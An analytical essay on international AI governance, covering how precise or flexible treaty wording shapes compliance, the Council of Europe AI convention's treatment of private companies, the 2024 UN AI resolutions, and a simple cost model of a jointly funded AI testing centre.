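The research covers different stages of an agreement. A lawyer advises on what a term permits, a legislature writes the term into national law, and that law gives an agency particular powers.

| | Linos and Pegram | Canfil | Park and Konken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | safeguards in the laws that founded human rights agencies | legal opinions on an invented satellite | year in which a country legislated an exception |
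| Wording | mostly "shall" against "may" | precise text against a mix of general and vague clauses | undefined terms such as "abuse" |
| Who interprets | governments and legislators | law students and lawyers | legislators |
| Main result | options did no better than omission | precise text failed to cover a new technology | democracies legislated sooner where treatment was scarce |
| Main weakness | firm wording overlapped with the commission model | no treaty was vague without also being general | effect on other countries not measured |

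None of these outcomes directly measures whether people are better protected. A country can have a strong agency on paper but underfund it, or have a patent exception and never use it.

Linos and Pegram found that loose wording had no measurable effect, whereas Canfil found that it restrained lawyers even when their client wanted freedom. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the imprecise treaty in Canfil's study still imposed a binding limit, and the lawyers had only to decide what it covered. Most of the flexible provisions in the Paris Principles, which Linos and Pegram studied, did not require anything. Imprecision about what an obligation covers is therefore much less damaging than doubt about whether there is an obligation.

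### What to expect from "trustworthy AI" and "appropriate human oversight"

Nobody has run these tests on AI agreements, so the predictions below are inferences from other fields.

Promises to encourage "trustworthy AI" will probably change little by themselves. The word is vague, and AI declarations such as New Delhi's usually surround it with the options and conditions that failed in the Paris Principles. Where the same agreement contains a definite task, such as publishing an annual report, reluctant governments are likely to do the task and neglect the rest. Writing about the 2015 Paris climate agreement on the political science website Good Authority, Linos and Pegram similarly feared that governments would concentrate on its firm provisions about emissions at the expense of adapting to climate change, which the agreement asks for only "as appropriate".

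"Appropriate human oversight" is imprecise in two ways. "Human oversight" is fairly general, so officials in different countries would probably agree that it covers new products, such as AI agents that work for hours without instructions. "Appropriate" is vague, so they would probably disagree about how much oversight an agent needs. One government might require a person to approve each payment the agent makes, while another might accept a person who can switch it off. If Canfil is right, agreement on whether the duty applies should survive technological change better than agreement on what it requires. Even the first kind of agreement depends on the text creating a duty. If the text only invites governments to consider oversight, lawyers have nothing to interpret strictly.

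Governments that write detailed rules early will probably have the most influence over what the phrase comes to mean. The EU's AI Act already contains a few. For example, it requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A company that sells such systems in several regions may find it cheaper to build this check into all of them, and legislators elsewhere could copy the rule. But the requirement does not apply until December 2027, so other governments have time to write different rules. The Brazilian case also suggests that a powerful government can tolerate another country's definition for years without accepting it.

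More exact wording would not solve every problem, because AI changes faster than chemistry. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely through society, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A developer who built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would escape that presumption, as novichok escaped the lists. The Act therefore also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a general ban with a list that members can amend, but the Commission can update its threshold without a rival power's consent, which governments negotiating a global agreement would need. Canfil adds that states confident of staying ahead in a technology may prefer specific rules, since their next inventions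 are likely to fall outside them.

Researchers could test the prediction about "trustworthy AI" within a few years. They could list the safeguards that an international AI text states firmly, states loosely or omits, and count how many of each appear in national laws passed afterwards. The result would be harder to interpret than the Paris Principles result, because governments negotiated the AI texts themselves and chose which promises to word loosely.

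## The Council of Europe AI convention and its choice of means

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding treaty on AI, so it is a more serious test of flexible drafting than the summit declarations. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

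The convention aims to make AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Under Article 1, each party must "adopt or maintain" appropriate laws or other measures to give effect to the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). "Maintain" means that a government whose existing laws are good enough need not pass new ones. The explanatory report issued with the treaty also counts official guidance, court decisions and agreements with industry as measures (Council of Europe, 2024).

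The commentary treats states' human rights duties as obligations of result, meaning that a state may choose its methods as long as it achieves the required outcome. For some provisions, an outsider can check the outcome fairly easily. For example, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) explains that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions before an authority. The duty to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" is much harder to check because the treaty gives no measure of adequacy.

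### Which uses of AI Article 3 covers

Chapters II to VI contain most of the convention's duties, such as protecting privacy, providing remedies and assessing risks. Article 3 determines which uses of AI they apply to.

| Use of AI | What a party must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf | apply the convention | a city that uses AI to decide on housing benefit |
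| By other companies | address the risks, by a method the party declares | a retailer that uses AI to choose staff |
| To protect national security | nothing under the convention, on the understanding that it respects international law | an intelligence service that searches intercepted messages |
| In research, before a system is available for use | very little, unless testing could interfere with people's rights | a laboratory that trains a new model |
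| In national defence | nothing, because defence is outside the treaty | an army's targeting system |

Every party to the convention must address the risks that private companies' AI creates for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it may choose how. When it signs or ratifies, it states in a declaration whether it will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can amend the declaration at any time.

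According to the commentary, a party must have actual measures in place to address a risk, not just acknowledge it. These measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation. A government could therefore rely on a code of conduct that companies are free to ignore and argue that it had met a binding obligation. Whether it was right would depend on the meaning of "appropriate", which the treaty does not define.

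The exemption for national security is weaker than the one for defence, since a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security activities but may do so. According to the commentary, the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. A police force that scans faces to find burglars would have to follow the convention, while an intelligence service could use the same software to find spies without following it. The treaty does not define national security, and no body it creates can overrule a government's claim that an activity falls under the exemption.

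### How the negotiators reached this text

The Council of Europe started preparatory work in 2019, but serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's 27 members, had slowed the talks until it received a mandate, because EU legislators were still working on the AI Act. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, including a government negotiator, a Commission representative and two members of the negotiating committee's bureau. The interviews suggest that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote.

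American negotiators would accept binding rules for public authorities and their contractors but not for other companies. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies, so the negotiators had little authority to promise more. Britain, Canada and Japan supported them. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, an early 2024 account by the law firm Akin, adds Israel to the group and reports that all five countries had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

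These governments wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover companies only if a party chose to include them. The Commission wanted companies covered by default, with a right to opt out. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* describes the Commission's proposed compromise, a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations. A determined government could have kept its companies out under either system, but an opt-out would have required Washington to exempt American companies openly from a human rights treaty, which Hoxtell calls politically inconvenient.

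SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* reports, contrary to its headline, that three industry groups wrote to the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, asking him not to support binding requirements for companies. They were responding to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had written to him in favor of such requirements. In Canada, campaign groups and academics sent their government an open letter against exempting companies, according to CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*.

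European campaigners such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now also wanted independent oversight and explicit bans on unacceptable uses. They had little access to the talks, because governments kept them out of the drafting group and treated its documents as confidential. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement in Article 16 to assess AI systems' impact on human rights. They did not get the bans. Instead, each party decides for itself whether any use is incompatible with human rights.

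The Commission was ready to accept a more flexible text to bring in more countries. Like Germany, France, Spain and at least five other member states, it thought wide participation mattered more than ambition. The EU had little to lose, since the AI Act would bind companies there whatever the treaty required.

The negotiators finished in March 2024. Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in, which is accurate for the treaty's detailed principles but misleading about companies in general. Article 3 requires every party to address the risks that companies create, so a government that did nothing about them would break the treaty.

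The two main negotiators, the United States and the EU, switched sides on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on how their security services used AI. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states control their own security and had already excluded it from the AI Act. Each side thus avoided an obligation it lacked the authority to accept. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova also traces the treaty's different treatment of public authorities and companies to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

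The flexible text also let leaders describe the convention in ways that suited them. When the EU signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the European AI Act "goes global" (Eunews), although no other signatory had agreed to adopt the Act.

### What the EU and Ukraine declared

Three signatories had filed declarations about private companies by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway's government declared in a single sentence that it would apply Chapters II to VI to them. The EU said it would do the same "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU law might contribute. The Commission's proposal for ratification made EU law the only means of carrying out the convention, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*. Ukraine's government chose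 "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

Suppose a company sells a program for ranking job applicants to retailers in France and Ukraine. The AI Act classes such programs as high-risk, so in France the company will have to meet requirements such as robustness and human oversight, and authorities will be able to fine it if it does not. The convention would not require Ukraine to adopt any rule specific to AI. The government could apply its general law against discrimination and publish guidance for employers. A rejected applicant in France could then point to duties that the company would not have in Ukraine, but both governments would have a good case that they had complied with Article 3.

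If a Ukrainian ministry used the same program to hire civil servants, the whole convention would apply. The rules within one country could therefore depend on who used the software.

The drafters expected parties that chose other measures to develop their approach over time. The convention sets no deadline for Ukraine to do this, but Ukraine probably will, mainly because it is a candidate for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act as a member.

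A promise to apply the convention's principles in full does not determine what companies must do. The EU ratified the convention in May 2026, and in July its legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The wording of the EU's declaration did not change, but the law it relies on will require less of companies in the meantime. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to them.

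### Signatures, ratifications and the American position

The Dutch database lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. Only the EU has ratified the convention. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău on 15 May.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more governments had ratified it the day after the October count, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

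The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, none of which has signed separately, so the three ratifications required from Council members will probably have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, including Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The treaty could therefore take effect with only the EU and four very small countries as parties.

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has neither ratified the convention nor filed a declaration. Hoxtell wrote in November 2025 that ratification was "highly unlikely" under the Trump administration, and nothing since then suggests otherwise. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as telling an audience in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business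 of governance". He was speaking about AI policy in general, and added that officials were discussing joint work with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes but had not decided how to proceed.

The drafters tried to make ratification easier for countries like the United States. Article 33 contains the only reservation the treaty permits, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to what its constitution allows the central government to do. According to the commentary, the purpose was to let as many countries as possible join. In return, the federal government must tell its constituent states about the provisions within their powers "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. The Trump administration has instead warned American states against regulating AI.

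### Whether the follow-up body can narrow the differences

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. They can discuss the effects of each other's declarations, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes. Their recommendations will not be binding, though under the commentary, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. The treaty creates no court and sets no timetable for meetings. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

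The duty to report is firmer. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically afterward, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. A government that chose "other appropriate measures" will have to explain what they were. If the treaty took effect in February 2027, the first reports would be due by February 2029.

How much the reports reveal will depend on their format, which the conference will determine under its rules of procedure. The parties must adopt those rules by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so one reluctant government could hold out for a weak procedure. Hoxtell expects the earliest parties to have the most influence over the rules and EU members to be the largest group among them. But the EU ratified as a single party, so it may have only one voice.

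The other early parties may well be European countries, such as Norway, that also intend to apply the principles to companies. They could probably agree on strict reporting requirements, but they have few differences to narrow. The governments that resisted covering companies can stay out until they see what the conference requires. Hoxtell notes that close scrutiny could deter potential members.

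A party can weaken its declaration later. Each new national pledge under the 2015 Paris climate agreement is supposed to go further than the last, but the AI convention has no equivalent rule. Norway could switch to "other appropriate measures" by sending the Council's Secretary General a new declaration.

A common assessment method might do more than the conference. The Council of Europe and Britain's Alan Turing Institute developed HUDERIA, a voluntary procedure for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. About 100 people from 30 countries attended HUDERIA training in June 2025. If Norwegian and Ukrainian regulators both used it on recruitment software, they could compare the effects of their different rules. States that have not signed the treaty can also use it.

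Council members are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. Hoxtell reports that the court could draw on the convention and its commentary when deciding cases involving AI. This could bring Ukrainian and Norwegian practice closer together, but it would not affect the United States, Canada or Japan, over which the court has no jurisdiction.

### Whether the clause empties the treaty

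Critics thought the treaty's treatment of companies left it with little force. In Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, they argued that the treaty would lose credibility without the private sector, which does most AI research and development. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty* reported that the EU's data protection supervisor called the text a "missed opportunity". Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* warned that states would be able to "pick and choose" whether to apply its provisions to companies.

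The argument for the flexible text is that a stricter one would have lost important signatories, and the signatures support this. All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed it. Britain, Israel and the United States did so on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. But none of the five has ratified the convention or filed a declaration, so the concession has not yet produced a binding commitment from any of them. Article 3 is probably not the only reason they have not ratified, because Norway accepted the fuller duties and has not ratified either.

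It is also unclear how many people a stricter text would have protected. Companies in the EU are subject to the AI Act anyway, and Norway's government chose to apply the principles to companies without having to. A stricter treaty would have made a difference mainly in countries that were willing to sign it but would not otherwise have regulated companies to the same standard. Ukraine may be one, as may Uruguay, which signed in September 2025. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile and Ghana, among others, have shown interest in becoming observers.

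The criticism is most serious for countries with little experience of regulating AI. Hoxtell thinks the convention could be a useful starting point for them, but they may also follow its text closely when they write their first laws. Chile did this with the Paris Principles on human rights agencies, using an optional clause to leave out a power that its neighbours' agencies had. A new party to the AI convention could likewise cite "other appropriate measures" as a reason not to regulate companies.

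The negotiators could have reduced this risk without imposing rules on American companies by requiring any party that chose other measures to name them in its declaration. Ukraine's declaration would then have had to identify a law, an agency or at least a code of conduct. The Conference of the Parties can still ask for this information in the reports, but by then a government may have been a party for up to two years without having to provide it.

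## Commitments that two sides support for different reasons

In a dual-purpose commitment, governments agree on an exact action without specifying why each of them wants it. In the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, they agreed on a goal and left the means open.

Suppose two governments each promise to open a public centre for testing AI systems by the end of 2028, with at least 30 engineers. One is worried about dangerous AI, and the other wants more skilled workers. An auditor could check the promise by counting engineers, without asking about motives. If they had promised "trustworthy AI" instead, they would probably have disagreed about what to count.

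### Agreeing on cases and agreeing on principles

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people with different philosophies can settle legal disputes. They agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, and when they disagree about an abstract principle, they turn to something more specific. For example, three judges may agree that a city must let a group march because the city let a similar group march a month earlier, even if one thinks free speech helps people find the truth, another thinks it is a natural right, and the third cares only that officials treat everyone alike.

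Sunstein presented this as an older observation, beginning the first of his lectures on *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who noticed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. People who write a constitution can agree on abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech", while people who live under one can agree on particular doctrines and practices. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is an abstract formula, so governments that agree on it still face the problems of vague wording. A commitment that two sides support for different reasons needs agreement on a particular practice.

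In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. He answered that each group could support a shared conception of political justice from within its own beliefs. In his main example, one group supports basic liberties because its faith teaches toleration, another because it holds a liberal philosophy such as Kant's, and a third because it finds the political values convincing enough without any wider doctrine.

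Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that rivals accept only while it suits them. His typical example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each keeps the treaty because breaking it would be against its interests, but either may abandon it if conditions change. He thought that Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could have accepted toleration only as a *modus vivendi*, since each faith held that rulers should suppress heresy. To distinguish the two kinds of agreement, Rawls asked whether a group would go on supporting the arrangement after becoming dominant.

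Sunstein's judges need to agree only about the case in front of them, whereas Rawls's citizens agree on general principles and think them morally right. Agreement on a single action is therefore easier to reach, but the parties are less likely to keep it after the balance of power shifts. Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy and left relations between states for later work. By his test, most agreements between rival governments on AI would be *modi vivendi*.

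### From experts and cultures to states

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues drew on a workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan for *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people often suppose. Where real differences remain, they recommended looking for an overlapping consensus on norms and practical guidelines. They cited the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that Buddhism and Western philosophies differ over the importance of the individual human agent but can support the same human rights.

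Critics of this approach had warned that norms with several justifications may be too thin to have moral content, or too fragile to last. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm is more robust when several traditions support it. The reply is convincing if each tradition endorses the norm, but a government may sign for reasons unrelated to its citizens' moral traditions, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accepted would be a concern. They also cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an example of agreement without shared ethics, but the treaty is a poor precedent for AI because no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

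*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) brought incompletely theorized agreements into the debate by proposing them for AI policy experts. Some experts worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about far more advanced systems in the future. Stix and Maas thought the two groups could set their disagreement aside if it was hard to resolve and they shared an urgent practical problem. For example, both groups might want researchers to be more careful about publishing work that others could misuse, one because of criminals and the other because of future AI.

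Arms control offers an encouraging precedent. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet scientists. They persuaded important American officials, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

Stix and Maas's proposal needs several changes to apply to states. Experts gain from a united front because they are trying to persuade policymakers. States are the policymakers, so each has to gain from the action itself, and by more than it would from acting alone.

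Governments also care about who becomes more powerful. A government may lose a good deal if the agreed action strengthens a rival's industry or army, whereas a researcher who worries about future AI loses little if a colleague reduces bias.

Someone must also check that each state has done its part. Experts can usually leave this to the officials who carry out a policy, but states share no such officials. Rawls thought that even agreement on justice was worthless without agreed ways of judging evidence. Two governments that promise to test AI systems would likewise need to agree on what counts as a test.

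One of Stix and Maas's conditions is that both sides share an urgent issue. This condition can be looser for states, because two governments can take the same action to solve different urgent problems.

### Two UN resolutions

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on non-military AI, one led by the United States and one by China. It adopted both without a vote, which shows only that no government objected strongly enough to demand one. Sponsorship is better evidence of support, because a sponsor puts its name to the draft.

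| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Date of adoption | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Main subject | safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Sponsors named on the draft | 55, without China | 28, without the United States |
| Sponsors by adoption | the United States and 123 others, including China | more than 140, including the United States |

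The American and Chinese resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly had almost entirely different early sponsors. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia sponsored the drafts of both the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and the Chinese text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The later sponsor total for the American text comes from DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024), and the total for the Chinese text comes from Fortune (2024). According to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024), China joined the sponsors of the American text only at the last minute.

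The two governments gave different reasons for their own texts. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative told the Assembly that AI-generated content could damage political debate in an election year and that no government should use AI to undermine peace or human rights. She also expected AI to help countries catch up on their development goals. In July, the Chinese representative emphasised that developing countries could not fully benefit from AI and that the digital divide was widening, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*.

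Despite these differences, the first operative paragraph of each resolution begins with the same pledge to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The Chinese drafters also borrowed most of the American description of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, though they left out "privacy preserving". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the resolutions complementary because the American one was more general and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building. He also thanked the United States for its positive role.

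The shared pledge is close to a dual-purpose commitment, because an American official could support help for poorer countries as a way to spread safe AI, and a Chinese official as a way to narrow the divide. But the action is not exact, since governments "encourage" one another to provide training, technical assistance and money without naming amounts or dates. Stix and Maas had warned about this outcome, in which an agreement covers only broad principles. They called it the worst of both worlds, because the parties stop discussing their differences without gaining a concrete policy. The most definite task in the Chinese text required the UN Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's 2025–26 session.

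The Chinese text also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a clause that its sponsors could read in different ways. Fu cited this idea when he urged Washington to lift its sanctions, according to China Daily. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but it could still co-sponsor the text, perhaps because the clause does not name any country or measure.

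Governments took up the same subject that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. In the passage reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, they encouraged partnerships to train people and widen access to open models, data and computing power. Governments evidently find it easy to repeat this pledge, which does not itself fund any training.

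### The initiatives attached to the New Delhi declaration

The governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 also took note of several voluntary initiatives. The Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI concerns access to basic resources for developing AI.

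These initiatives are more concrete than a promise of inclusive AI. The Trusted AI Commons fits the dual-purpose model best. A European regulator could contribute a test for biased recruitment software because wider use would make results easier to compare. An Indian start-up could use the test because developing its own would be expensive. The two would not need to agree on how strictly governments should regulate recruitment.

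However, the endorsers only took note of these initiatives, so their signatures don't show that the initiatives were delivered. A launch event or a website is only slightly better evidence. Stronger evidence would be a ministry using a tool from the collection to reject or repair a system, or a project working in a second country after its original organisers had left.

### What each side gains from a testing centre

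Governments could make the UN pledge specific by promising to set up national testing centres. Each might agree to test any AI system that its ministries want to use in health care, welfare or policing, and to publish the results within 60 days.

A safety-minded state would gain information it could not easily collect itself. Safeguards that work in English can fail in languages with less training data, so engineers in Kenya might find that a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili. If the centres used the same tests, a fault found in one country could serve as a warning to all the others. The state would also have someone to call when an AI system caused an accident abroad.

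A state focused on development would gain engineers who could later work in its companies and universities. Its ministries could compare products before buying them and demand better terms from foreign suppliers. Local companies could have their systems tested cheaply, which would help them sell abroad. All this would be useful even to a government that thought warnings about advanced AI were exaggerated.

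The same centre would fit both UN resolutions. In the American text, governments encourage testing before AI systems are deployed, and in the Chinese one they encourage "capacity-building centres". A donor could therefore accurately describe the centre as a safety project at home, while the host could just as accurately describe it as a development project.

Even an exact commitment leaves some decisions open. The centre's director must decide which systems to test first. The donor might want to start with advanced models that could help criminals attack computer networks, while the host might want to start with a program that advises farmers. The two sides can sign the agreement without arguing about why testing matters, but the argument can return every year when the director plans the budget.

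### How support can fail

A calculation with invented figures shows how such a centre could lose its support. Suppose it costs 10 a year, of which the donor pays 6 and the host pays 4. Let s be the share of the budget that goes to safety testing, with the rest going to training and services for local companies. The donor values a full year of testing at 12 and gains nothing from the other work. The host values a full year of testing at 4 and a full year of the other work at 12. Their net gains are then

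donor: 12s − 6

host: 4s + 12(1 − s) − 4 = 8 − 8s

If testing takes 60 per cent of the budget, the donor gains 1.2 and the host 3.2, so both support the centre. But the donor loses money if testing falls below half of the budget, while the host gains more as testing's share shrinks.

The host runs the centre, so money is likely to drift towards the aim that the host prefers. At 40 per cent, the donor loses 1.2 a year and has a reason to leave. The host would then have to pay the full 10, which is worthwhile only if testing takes no more than a quarter of the budget, so the centre would survive mainly as a training school.

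The donor could insist on a minimum share for testing, but this would be awkward under the two UN resolutions, in which governments agreed that help should follow developing countries' own needs, policies and priorities. A minimum share might also add less testing than it seems to. If the host would have hired ten testers anyway, a donor that pays for them is really paying for whatever the host buys with the savings. Paying for each published test result would be safer, provided the donor paid only for tests beyond those the host already carried out.

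Shared capability may also help a rival. Suppose that the donor loses 4 for a full year of work that strengthens the host's industry. Its net gain becomes

12s − 4(1 − s) − 6 = 16s − 10

The donor now needs at least 62.5 per cent of the budget to go to testing, so the centre that both sides previously supported, which spends 60 per cent on testing, no longer meets that requirement.

This problem is serious for the United States and China, but how serious depends on what they share. Advanced chips can train a military system as easily as test a chatbot. Remote access to computing power is easier to limit, because the supplier can monitor how much the centre uses and switch it off. Test methods cost even less to share, although a method for finding a model's weaknesses can also help someone attack it. If Washington makes countries choose between the American and Chinese camps, a centre that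 accepted help from both might lose one donor, whatever the two had shared.

Support can also end when one side loses its original reason. If a new government values a full year of testing at 5 instead of 12, it will not give up 6 for it, even if the centre does nothing else. Stix and Maas called their proposed agreements potentially brittle for a similar reason. People who have not examined their disagreement may not know which future question will divide them.

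American policy since 2024 has partly tested this. The representative who introduced the American resolution spoke of both risks and development. Two years later, in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios dismissed the concern with risk but still offered developing countries finance for American AI. American support for access outlasted the change of administration because exports provided a new reason for it. The kind of help changed, however, and a loan to buy an American system might widen access to AI in Kenya without training anyone there to test it.

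Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues for revising Rawls's view that self-interest cannot motivate people to moderate their demands or cooperate. Rawls thought that a *modus vivendi* could develop into an overlapping consensus if people came to value an arrangement that had served them well. Similarly, a ministry that accepted a testing centre to get trained engineers might come to depend on its warnings about faulty products.

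Governments cannot count on this, so the order in which they fulfill their promises matters. If the donor trains engineers in the first two years, they will keep their skills after it withdraws, whereas if it spends the same money on a yearly subscription to foreign computing power, the host will lose access when the payments stop.
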